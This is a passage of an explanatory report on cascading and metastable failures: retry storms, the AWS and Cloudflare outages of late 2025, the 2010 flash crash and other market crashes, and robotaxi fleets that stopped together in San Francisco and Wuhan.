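Bronson and colleagues found metastable failures much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. In October 2025, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, from AWS and several universities, published a method for predicting them in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*. Their model describes a server by two numbers: u, the number of requests in the queue or in progress, and v, the number waiting to be retried. A new request raises u by one and a finished one lowers it by one. The model gives the rate of every such change, so one can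 draw an arrow at each point (u, v) to show where the system is likely to go next.

Without retries, a queue tends to empty if capacity exceeds demand and to fill if it does not. With retries, the same system can have both tendencies. A short queue returns to normal, but a queue beyond a tipping point fills up and leads to more retries. Alvaro and colleagues think queueing theory was of so little use for understanding metastable failures partly because its standard models leave out retries.

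In their main example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Users wait nine seconds and then retry up to three times. The queue was still full 600 seconds after a simulated 200-second spike. When the researchers limited demand to 8 requests a second, the server recovered quickly. The worst-case rule would have required a cut to 2.5. The milder cut worked because the full queue held about 100 requests, or ten seconds of work, so it had to shrink only a little before replies arrived within nine seconds again.

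The length of a server's queue can matter more than its spare capacity. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server running at half its capacity. Requests timed out after five seconds and could be retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge, the server recovered if its queue could hold 35 requests, but stayed stuck if it could hold 150. At 10 requests a second, a full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to clear, which is within the time limit. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, so the server's replies came too late to be useful.

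The method has so far covered only systems in which clients send requests and wait for replies. It also works with averages, and its raw numbers differ from those of detailed simulations, so the researchers adjust the model to match short simulation runs. Isaacs and colleagues use the model, which takes seconds, to narrow the search before they run simulations, which take minutes, and trials on real machines with dummy work, which take hours. Retries made up a 20% larger share of requests in the trial than in the simulation, and the researchers had not yet explained the difference. The engineers who run the services trust only a stress test of the real system. Still, Alvaro and colleagues report that they can now find and reproduce these failures within hours rather than weeks.

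### Is overload the cause or the symptom?

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (June 2026) disputes the usual description of these failures as self-sustaining overload. It argues that overload is a symptom, and that treating the symptom leads to crude remedies such as turning users away. The underlying fault, in its account, is a cycle of components that would each settle down if left alone, but whose recovery actions disturb one another. In a retry storm, for example, users' software resends unanswered requests, which lengthens the server's queue. The server processes its queue in order, so it spends its time on old copies while new requests expire.

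The paper proves, under its assumptions, that a metastable failure requires such a cycle. The cycle alone is not enough, because the order and timing of the work must also favour the harmful steps. Two changes could break the loop without requiring the operators to turn anyone away. The server could answer new requests before repeated ones, or the users' software could wait longer after each failure, as Jacobson's exponential backoff does.

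The paper's best evidence is an incident at a large gaming platform, where a manager program kept a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it a regular signal called a heartbeat. When some servers crashed, the others became so busy that they missed heartbeats. The program put those servers to sleep immediately, but the replacements it woke took time to start. Too few servers were then running, so the replacements became overloaded and missed heartbeats too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling, even after the crashed ones were available again. The researchers proved, in a model of the system, that the oscillation would end if the program delayed each sleep order until the replacements were running.

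This is weaker evidence against the older description than the paper suggests, because the servers missed heartbeats precisely when they were overloaded. It does show that engineers can miss a metastable failure if they look only for long queues and slow replies. Operators can use the overload account during an outage to work out how much load to remove, while designers can use the account based on cycles to help prevent the next one.

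### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, AWS's database service DynamoDB became unreachable in Northern Virginia. Many other services depended on it, and heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that the messaging app Signal was down for hours. AWS's post-mortem, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025), describes a programming error followed by a separate overload.

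The error was in the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn a name into a network address. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the plans into effect. Two of them, here called A and B, got in each other's way:

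1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them.
3. Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main entry and, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. Enactor B's clean-up routine deleted plans that were many generations old, including the one that A had just put into use.

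The deletion emptied the entry for DynamoDB and left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. AWS ran three Enactors so that updates would continue if one failed, but this kind of race can happen only when at least two are running. This clearly illustrates Perrow's point that redundant parts can create new interactions.

Engineers restored the directory at 2:25 a.m., after about two and a half hours, but another system then collapsed. EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers, has a manager program that keeps a "lease" on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since midnight, and EC2 could not start new virtual servers on machines without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the manager program tried to renew all the missing leases. There were so many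 attempts that they timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", almost the same term Jacobson used in 1988.

The company had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines to clear their queues, and by 5:28 the program had renewed every lease. The loop had continued for about three hours after its trigger ended. AWS does not give the number of machines or the time limit, so outsiders can't calculate how close to the tipping point the system had been running.

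The recovery then caused trouble elsewhere. EC2 could start new virtual servers, but a backlog delayed their network settings. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, use automatic health checks to remove faulty machines. The checks failed on servers whose settings had not arrived and passed a little later, so the system kept removing healthy capacity and putting it back. This overloaded the health checks, and the resulting delays set off an automatic switch that took more capacity out of service. Engineers turned the switch off at 9:36 a.m., and the event ended at 2:20 p.m. The metastable failure does not account for all of those last hours, because engineers spent some of them clearing backlogs and carefully lifting the limits on new requests.

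No part of this chain required AI, and each mechanism was familiar. Relying on a check that is no longer valid is a well-known programming error, and the overload resembled the one in 1986. AWS already tested its systems at large scale, but it is now adding tests of how the lease program recovers. It will also adjust the flow of incoming work to the length of the queue. A test that let all the leases expire and then restored DynamoDB could have revealed the overload even if no one had foreseen the DNS error.

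### Cloudflare, November 2025

A month later, Cloudflare had an outage that began with a file for a machine-learning model. Cloudflare's network carries and protects traffic for many websites, and one of its products uses the model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The file lists the "features", or traits of a request, that the model uses to make this estimate. A database query produces a new version of the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network.

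According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), engineers changed the database's access permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November to improve security. The change worked correctly, but the query that built the feature file did not specify which part of the database to search, so it now found a second set of entries and returned duplicates. The proxies, the programs that pass traffic between visitors and websites, reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so that the model used. The new file exceeded that limit, and the newer version of the proxy, which had no code to handle the error, crashed, so visitors saw error pages. Cloudflare says the file doubled, but doubling 60 features would give only 120, so the file must have grown by more than that or started with a longer list. Outside measurements by ThousandEyes (2025) also pointed to server errors rather than lost connections.

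The network then recovered and failed several times. Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, so the query returned a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it ran on. The changing symptoms led engineers to suspect an attack, and by coincidence the company's status page, hosted by other companies, also went down. Engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24. They sent out an older file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

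The main outage lasted only as long as the proxies kept receiving bad files, so it was not metastable. A small overload followed when users who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's control panel all tried again. Their retries slowed the control panel from about 14:40 until engineers added capacity at 15:30.

The software around the AI model failed before it could use the file, so the model did not misjudge anybody's traffic and the outage was not a failure of AI. If the bot detector had been a list of handwritten rules with the same size limit, the same query would have crashed the same proxies. It would also have made no difference whether an engineer or an AI agent with access to the live system had changed the permissions. An AI component fails in its own right when it receives valid input and produces a harmful output, as this model would have done if it had taken everyone with a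 new web browser for a bot.

A software fault can easily be mistaken for an AI failure. The older version of Cloudflare's proxy kept running on the bad file but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as a bot. Websites that block bots would have turned away real visitors. To those visitors it would have looked like the AI's mistake, but the zeros did not come from the model's judgement. A count of AI failures based on outward effects would include cases like this one, so the count has to be based on the steps that caused each failure.

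The model still contributed indirectly to the outage. Bots change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare updates the detector every few minutes and sends each new file to the whole network at once. Because the whole network relied on the same file, one bad version caused a common-cause failure. Any fast-changing filter has the same problem, with or without machine learning. Cloudflare now plans to check its own files as strictly as it checks user input, and to add more switches for turning features off across the network.

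## Financial markets: the flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss within about a quarter of an hour. No news explained either movement. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

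The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth roughly $50,000. The E-mini trades through an order book, a computerised list of standing offers to buy (bids) or sell at stated prices. Anyone selling immediately has to take the highest bid, then the next highest, and so on. A market is liquid if it has enough bids near the current price that a large sale hardly moves the price.

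Nobody in the E-mini market had a duty to post bids. Much of the buying and selling came from high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within thousandths of a second and rarely hold a position for long. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues count 16 high-frequency accounts out of more than 15,000. Those 16 made up 34% of the trading in the three days before the crash.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

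At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with prices already swinging and bids getting scarcer, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The press later identified the company as Waddell & Reed. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had made a similar sale within the previous year using methods that did take account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts then took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

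At first there were buyers: high-frequency traders, investors who meant to keep the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall in prices to the stock market.

The high-frequency traders soon held about as many contracts as they were willing to hold. Shortly before the low point, they sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped further. With few outside buyers left, they traded largely with one another, which the CFTC and SEC compare to passing a hot potato. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200.

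By 2:45:28 the order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that sales of 1,100 contracts drove the price down 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. The gap between the best bid and the best offer, normally 0.25 points, widened to 6.5 points.

An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. It does this when a cascade of stop orders would otherwise move the E-mini by more than 6 points. Stop orders are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, so one trader's order can push the price down to the level that triggers the next trader's. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the reopening price. The price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the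 drop.

Many individual shares were still falling when the futures began to recover. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Small investors' stop orders had reached a market with almost no buyers, so the shares sold at placeholder bids that nobody had expected to be used. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

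### How the 9% rule could feed itself

A rule tied to volume treats heavy trading as a sign that the market can absorb a large sale, which is reasonable on most days. But a contract adds to volume every time it changes hands. If the fund company sells a contract to one trader, who sells it to a second, who sells it to a third, the volume is three, although nobody has yet bought the contract to keep.

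Suppose other people's business comes to 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the original sale. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, its sales in the next are

0.09 × (20,000 + mS).

When buyers keep what they buy, m is 1 and the sales settle at about 2,000 a minute. When m is 8, they settle at about 6,400 a minute, with no increase in real demand. When m is above 11.1 (1/0.09), the sales grow every minute until the order is complete. The equation has the same form as Jacobson's model of a congested network, with 0.09m in place of γ.

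Themis Trading, a broker critical of high-frequency traders, calculated from the regulators' figures that about 424,000 contracts changed hands from 2:41 to 2:44. To meet its target of 9 per cent of volume, the program would have had to sell about 38,000 contracts in those minutes, but it sold only 35,000 during the whole fall. It must therefore have missed its target when trading was fastest, probably in part because it followed the previous minute's volume while volume was climbing.

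After the pause, the program sold the remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, at more than twice its earlier average speed, while the price was rising. So fast selling cannot be the whole explanation. Buyers had returned by then, and any account of the crash has to explain why they left.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators blamed a combination of the large sale, an already nervous market and the withdrawal of buyers. Sceptics replied that the sale was too small to explain the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, put the sale at 1.5% of an average day's trading. They had derived a formula from about 400,000 orders in individual shares to predict how far a sale of a given size moves the price. It predicts a fall of 0.6%, but the actual fall was 5.1%. They suggest that the speed of the sale magnified its effect. This is plausible, but their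 formula does not include speed, so it cannot confirm the suggestion.

Kirilenko and colleagues attribute the lack of buyers to the small positions the usual middlemen were willing to hold. They had records of every completed trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the accounts on both sides. The 16 high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower middlemen never held more than 1,500. Meanwhile, longer-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers wanted. Arbitrageurs and similar traders bought most of the excess.

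The high-frequency traders did not behave unusually, either. On ordinary days they tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, second by second, and the same statistical pattern held during the crash. This makes the crash a good example of emergent failure. However, in the 2011 draft of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had made the crash worse, though they had not triggered it, and in the 2014 draft they wrote that these traders had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. Both statements are compatible with the published finding, because the same pattern of trading can do much more damage in a thin market than in a deep one.

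The trade records include only orders that led to a trade, so they lack the most important information, which is who cancelled bids. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of this research, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

Some critics shift the blame from the fund company to other traders. Themis Trading argues that the fund company's order was harmless and that high-frequency traders did the damage by passing contracts among themselves. But without such a large seller, they would have had far fewer contracts to pass around. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund company could not have pushed the price down because it had only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen obtained the fund company's trading data and found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best available price.

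Menkveld and Yueshen offer their own explanation in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same main title. They argue that arbitrage between markets broke down, so a seller in Chicago could reach only the buyers in Chicago, although there was plenty of money elsewhere. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that the shares whose prices first drifted apart between exchanges were the first to crash. That order fits the theory, but it would also fit if the same loss of buyers had caused both the price gaps and the crashes. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive.

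### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in west London. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders the trader intends to cancel. The CFTC alleged in its complaint that he had "directly contributed" to the crash, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*.

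The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes Sarao's method. His program placed typically five large sell orders a few steps above the best offer. Whenever the market moved, the program moved the orders too, usually within half a second, so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling, the price dipped, and Sarao bought. He ran the program about 14 times on 6 May 2010. While it was active, its orders averaged more than 20% of the sell side of the order book.

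Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to one count of spoofing on a day in 2014. The facts he admitted in the plea include his trading on 6 May but do not mention a crash. The CFTC (2016) found that he had manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of prison because he had helped the government find other market cheats (*Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, Los Angeles Times, 2020).

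Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested whether Sarao's spoofing caused the crash, using order-book data with every change timed to the millisecond. They found a growing surplus of sell orders in the hour before the crash, as one would expect from spoofing, but it was well away from the current price. On the days they sampled, surpluses at that distance had almost no connection with where the price went next. They think it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash, and find the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data.

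Sarao's own record also suggests that his orders were not enough to cause a crash by themselves. He used the program about 3,650 times in all, including on the two days before the crash, but a flash crash happened on only one of the days he used it. His orders could still have contributed. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some trading programs may have reacted to sell orders deep in the book, and nobody can now rule this out because outsiders do not have the code that was running that day. The evidence that the fund company's sale contributed is much stronger, and Sarao's orders were at most one of many things that thinned the market.

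### Earlier crashes: 1987 and 2007

Automatic selling had triggered more automatic selling in markets long before 2010. In the 1980s, many large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling shares or index futures as prices fall. Suppose the rule is to sell a tenth of the portfolio after each 5% fall. If all the insured funds do so and their sales push prices down by another 5%, they must sell again. Traders discussed this danger before the crash of October 1987, so finding it did not require a new method.

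Economists disagreed afterwards about whether portfolio insurance had caused the crash. Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with the strategy, pointed out that the insured funds' sales on 19 October came to only 0.2% of the value of the American stock market, which seems too little to explain why prices fell by a fifth. Kyle and Obizhaeva answer that such comparisons ignore the pace of trading. They estimate that events in the market as a whole happen about 225 times faster than in a typical less-traded share, so selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is like selling 5% of that share's daily volume on 225 days in a row.

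| Event | Amount sold, as % of an average day's trading | Actual fall | Fall predicted by Kyle and Obizhaeva | Fall predicted by the conventional view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance, October 1987 | 67% | 32% | 17% | 0.6% |
| Large sale three days after the crash, 1987 | 2.3% | 22% | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Flash crash, 2010 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

The formula comes closer than the conventional view in all three cases, but it predicts only about half of the fall in the main crash of 1987. For the crash of 1929, it predicts a fall of 46%, when the actual fall was 25%. These results support the claim that forced sales can move a whole market a long way, but they do not establish how much of a given crash those sales caused.

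The large sale of 1987 is the most useful case for judging what was new in 2010. Three days after the main crash, big sell orders arrived at the opening of the futures market, and the press named George Soros as the seller. The price dropped by about a fifth and recovered within minutes. This flash crash happened on a trading floor where people shouted their orders, so the mechanism of the 2010 crash was not new. There is a stronger case that the conditions were new, because the E-mini fell by more than 1% in the last half-second before the pause, too fast for any human trader to step in.

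In August 2007, the loop involved investors with similar holdings. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) studied hedge funds that picked shares by statistical rules. These funds bought shares they expected to do well and sold short (sold borrowed shares) those they expected to do badly. Their holdings were similar because their rules were similar. When one fund had to close its positions quickly, it sold shares the others owned and bought back shares they had also sold short. The funds all lost money on both the shares they owned and those they had sold short, and some then had to cut their own positions.

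Khandani and Lo inferred the forced sale from hedge-fund returns and a simulation of one such strategy, since the funds do not publish their trades. In a 2011 follow-up, they traced the selling pressure to a short burst on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. They also concluded that middlemen withdrew money from the market from 8 August. The forced sale is still a hypothesis, but a good one. The same explanation would apply to AI investors that sell together because they share a model.

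### Knight Capital, a component failure

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its engineers had installed new software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old, unused function, and a setting used by the new software switched it on. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but an earlier change had disconnected the part that kept count, so it made millions of trades in 154 stocks. While looking for the fault, the engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made them behave like the eighth.

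Knight's failure and the flash crash had different causes, though newspapers often group them because a computer traded too fast in both. Knight's server would have sent the wrong orders in any market, and testing that server by itself would have revealed the fault. The fund company's program passed every such test, since it sold 9% of the volume as instructed.

The testers would have had to run the 9% rule against simulated traders who hold small positions and leave the market early to find its danger. Aldrich and colleagues later built a simulation in which large sell orders produce flash crashes. The risk of a crash in the simulation depends on the ratio of fast traders who take other people's bids to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth. An established method could therefore have found the problem if someone had applied it to the market and not just to one firm's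 software.

### Trading pauses and their record

The fall in futures ended at the five-second pause, which in Perrow's terms added slack to a tightly coupled system. Aldrich and colleagues are unsure whether the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of share trades had begun to arrive late just as the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have left because they could not trust the data and returned once they knew which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary. The label appeared shortly after the pause, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

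The regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well. But it warned that five seconds might be too short after big news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In the following years, American exchanges introduced limits that prevent a share from trading more than a set percentage away from its average price over the past five minutes, typically 5% for the largest companies. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. The old thresholds started at 10%, which was too high to trigger a halt on 6 May.

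The limits for individual shares were first severely tested on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy led to heavy selling at the opening. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities. Most were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep such a fund's price in line with its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of the shares had not opened or were paused, so the traders could not tell what the basket was worth and stayed away. Some funds fell by more than a third while the shares they held fell far less. The pauses prevented trades at one cent, but because they stopped securities one at a time, they also interrupted the arbitrage that would have corrected the prices.

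The halt for the whole market avoids that problem by stopping everything together. It took effect on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as investors reacted to the coronavirus pandemic. Each time, trading stopped after a 7% fall and resumed in an orderly way 15 minutes later. On the first three days the market still closed below the level at which trading had stopped, and on 16 March it lost 12%. In May 2010 buyers had withdrawn even though companies were worth as much as before, and a pause of a few seconds was enough to bring them back. A longer pause would not have helped in March 2020, because investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less.

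## Robotaxi fleets: cars that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

Driverless taxis have a safeguard that resembles a trading pause. A car that can't tell what to do next stops and waits, and traffic can usually get round a single stopped car. But many cars from a single fleet stopped in the road in San Francisco on the evening of 20 December 2025, and the same thing happened in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. In San Francisco, the stopped cars held up an ambulance and firefighters as well as ordinary traffic.

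### How a driverless car asks for help

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody at the wheel. When the software is uncertain, it can send a question to a person, who looks at the car's camera images and answers, a process Waymo calls remote assistance. The helpers advise but do not steer, and the car can reject their advice. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the helper then returns to a general pool, according to a Waymo letter published by the Office of Senator Ed Markey (2026). Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 people were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

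Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about half of the helpers work in the Philippines. Politicians have objected to this. Distance probably mattered little in the blackout, because a signal from abroad typically takes only a quarter of a second each way. The number of questions arriving at once matters far more, because a car waits until a helper is free to answer.

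Baidu, the Chinese company that runs the Wuhan fleet, works differently. It has people who can drive its cars remotely, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. At Waymo, only a response team based in the United States could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator for passenger services. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But in some cases a car sends a helper a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and stays stopped until the answer comes.

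The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above their usual level. Helpers took longer to reply, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo stopped taking passengers at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots. Waymo does not explain why the requests surged five hours after the first lights went out.

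Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to the post, Waymo adopted the confirmation rule as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, the company began revising the rule to suit the size of its fleet.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area that had lost power. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car, and in over 96% of these the car later drove on by itself. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the county transport agency SFCTA, reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

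The 1,593 stops are also a poor measure of how much trouble the confirmation rule caused. Waymo points out that they include waits in traffic jams, at busy merges and behind other stationary vehicles. The regulator meant to count only stops in which a car could not go on without help, but Waymo says that nobody can be sure a stop was of this kind without reviewing it. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo for passengers, objects that the count leaves out shorter stops, which can also cause long tailbacks at a dark junction. It notes that Waymo has not disclosed the number of requests, the response times or the number of cars that stalled at junctions while waiting for an answer. An outsider would need those figures to reconstruct the queue.

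### A queue for human helpers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 helpers are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they clear 80 requests a minute. If 70 requests arrive each minute, the cars get an answer almost at once. If 100 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 55 minutes, the time between the surge and Waymo's decision to suspend service, 1,100 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait about 14 minutes (1,100/80). If the rate then drops to 60 a minute, the helpers need another 55 minutes to clear the backlog.

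This calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a car waiting at a junction sends no new requests until it moves again. Suppose 1,200 cars each ask for help once in every 12 minutes of driving. When all are moving, they send 100 requests a minute. The queue stops growing when 960 cars are moving, because they send 80 requests a minute, which the helpers can handle. The other 240 cars are standing still, each for about three minutes. If the streets become so confusing that an answer takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the helpers can handle only 53 requests a minute. Then 560 cars are standing still at any moment, each for more than ten minutes.

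The waiting cars therefore limit the load on the helpers, whereas in a retry storm, the typical metastable failure, waiting users add to it. But the stopped cars hold up everyone else on the road. They also make the surrounding traffic harder to interpret, which could lead to more requests, slower answers and more stopped cars. Waymo has not published the data that would show whether this happened in San Francisco.

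The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested other ways the delays could have grown. Companies may sort and assign requests poorly when there are too many, making delays longer than the shortage of helpers alone would cause. Pictures from that evening also showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and a helper who answers the second car in a line cannot get it moving until somebody has dealt with the first.

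Smith also suggested that the cars might have lost their connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. In its account, Waymo mentions only the surge in requests. A patchy network could have made the delays worse, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

### The effect on emergency services

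The city gave its own account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. It lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case holding up a vehicle for 41 minutes.

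Fire department records show three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way of a response:

- At 2:20 p.m. firefighters arrived at the burning substation and had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on its way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A crew on its way to a building fire shortly after 5:30 p.m. found a Waymo car across the street.

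The last two fit Waymo's account of a backlog that began at about 5 p.m. The first happened more than two hours earlier, when Waymo says its cars were coping well, so the backlog can't fully explain the cars' effect on emergency crews.

Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also backed up. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one person was on the line for 53 minutes. At 5:45 p.m. a dispatcher was on hold about the car blocking the fire crew. A minute later the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive about it, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The dispatcher was still on hold at 5:53. Similarly, in June 2025, five calls produced no effective response until the mayor sent a text. Since July 2026, state law has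 required robotaxi companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Cars without passengers still had to get through the dark streets to park or reach a depot, and a backlog takes time to clear. SFMTA concedes that its records can't separate the effect of the stopped cars from that of the blackout, which also caused serious jams. It thinks its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down.

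### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped in the middle of the road in Wuhan. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic police officer who said at least 100 had stopped. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Baidu had over 1,000 driverless cars in the city.

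Some of the cars stopped on ring roads and elevated roads. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports several rear-end collisions. Police said nobody was hurt. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into fast or heavy traffic and stayed inside for nearly two hours. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), in a Korean trade paper, reports that the emergency-call function failed in some cars.

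Police blamed a "system failure", which could mean many things. According to 凤凰网科技, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. A passenger's account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) supports this. The passenger describes pressing the emergency button and hearing from customer service that there was a network fault. The same article cites an industry insider who thought an unexpected event had set off the cars' safety self-check. The two explanations are compatible, because such a check is meant to detect events like a lost connection.

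A lost connection is therefore the most likely cause, but Baidu had not published the cause or its remedy by September 2026. It is unclear why only about a tenth of the fleet stopped. The other cars may have been parked, or they may have kept their connection. A fault in only one group of servers or one part of the mobile network would need a different remedy from a failure of the whole cloud service.

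Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day. According to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026), China also suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and restored them in July. Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outer districts with simpler traffic.

In June 2026, the drafters of a mandatory Chinese safety standard for automated driving completed a version for approval. Under this draft, a car with an unstable connection, or without working remote assistance, must carry out a reasonable manoeuvre using its own systems rather than leave the problem to a remote helper. On an elevated road, this could mean driving slowly to the next exit. The draft would rule out cars that can drive safely only while online.

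### Why stopping is safe for one car and unsafe for a fleet

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that an automated car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Nuro, another American developer, told Senator Markey that its cars automatically come to a "safe state" if they lose all connection. Stopping is the obvious choice because a stationary car can't run anyone over, but whether a stop is safe depends on where the car is. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably "level 3", which still needs a person to take over, rather than "level 4", which does not.

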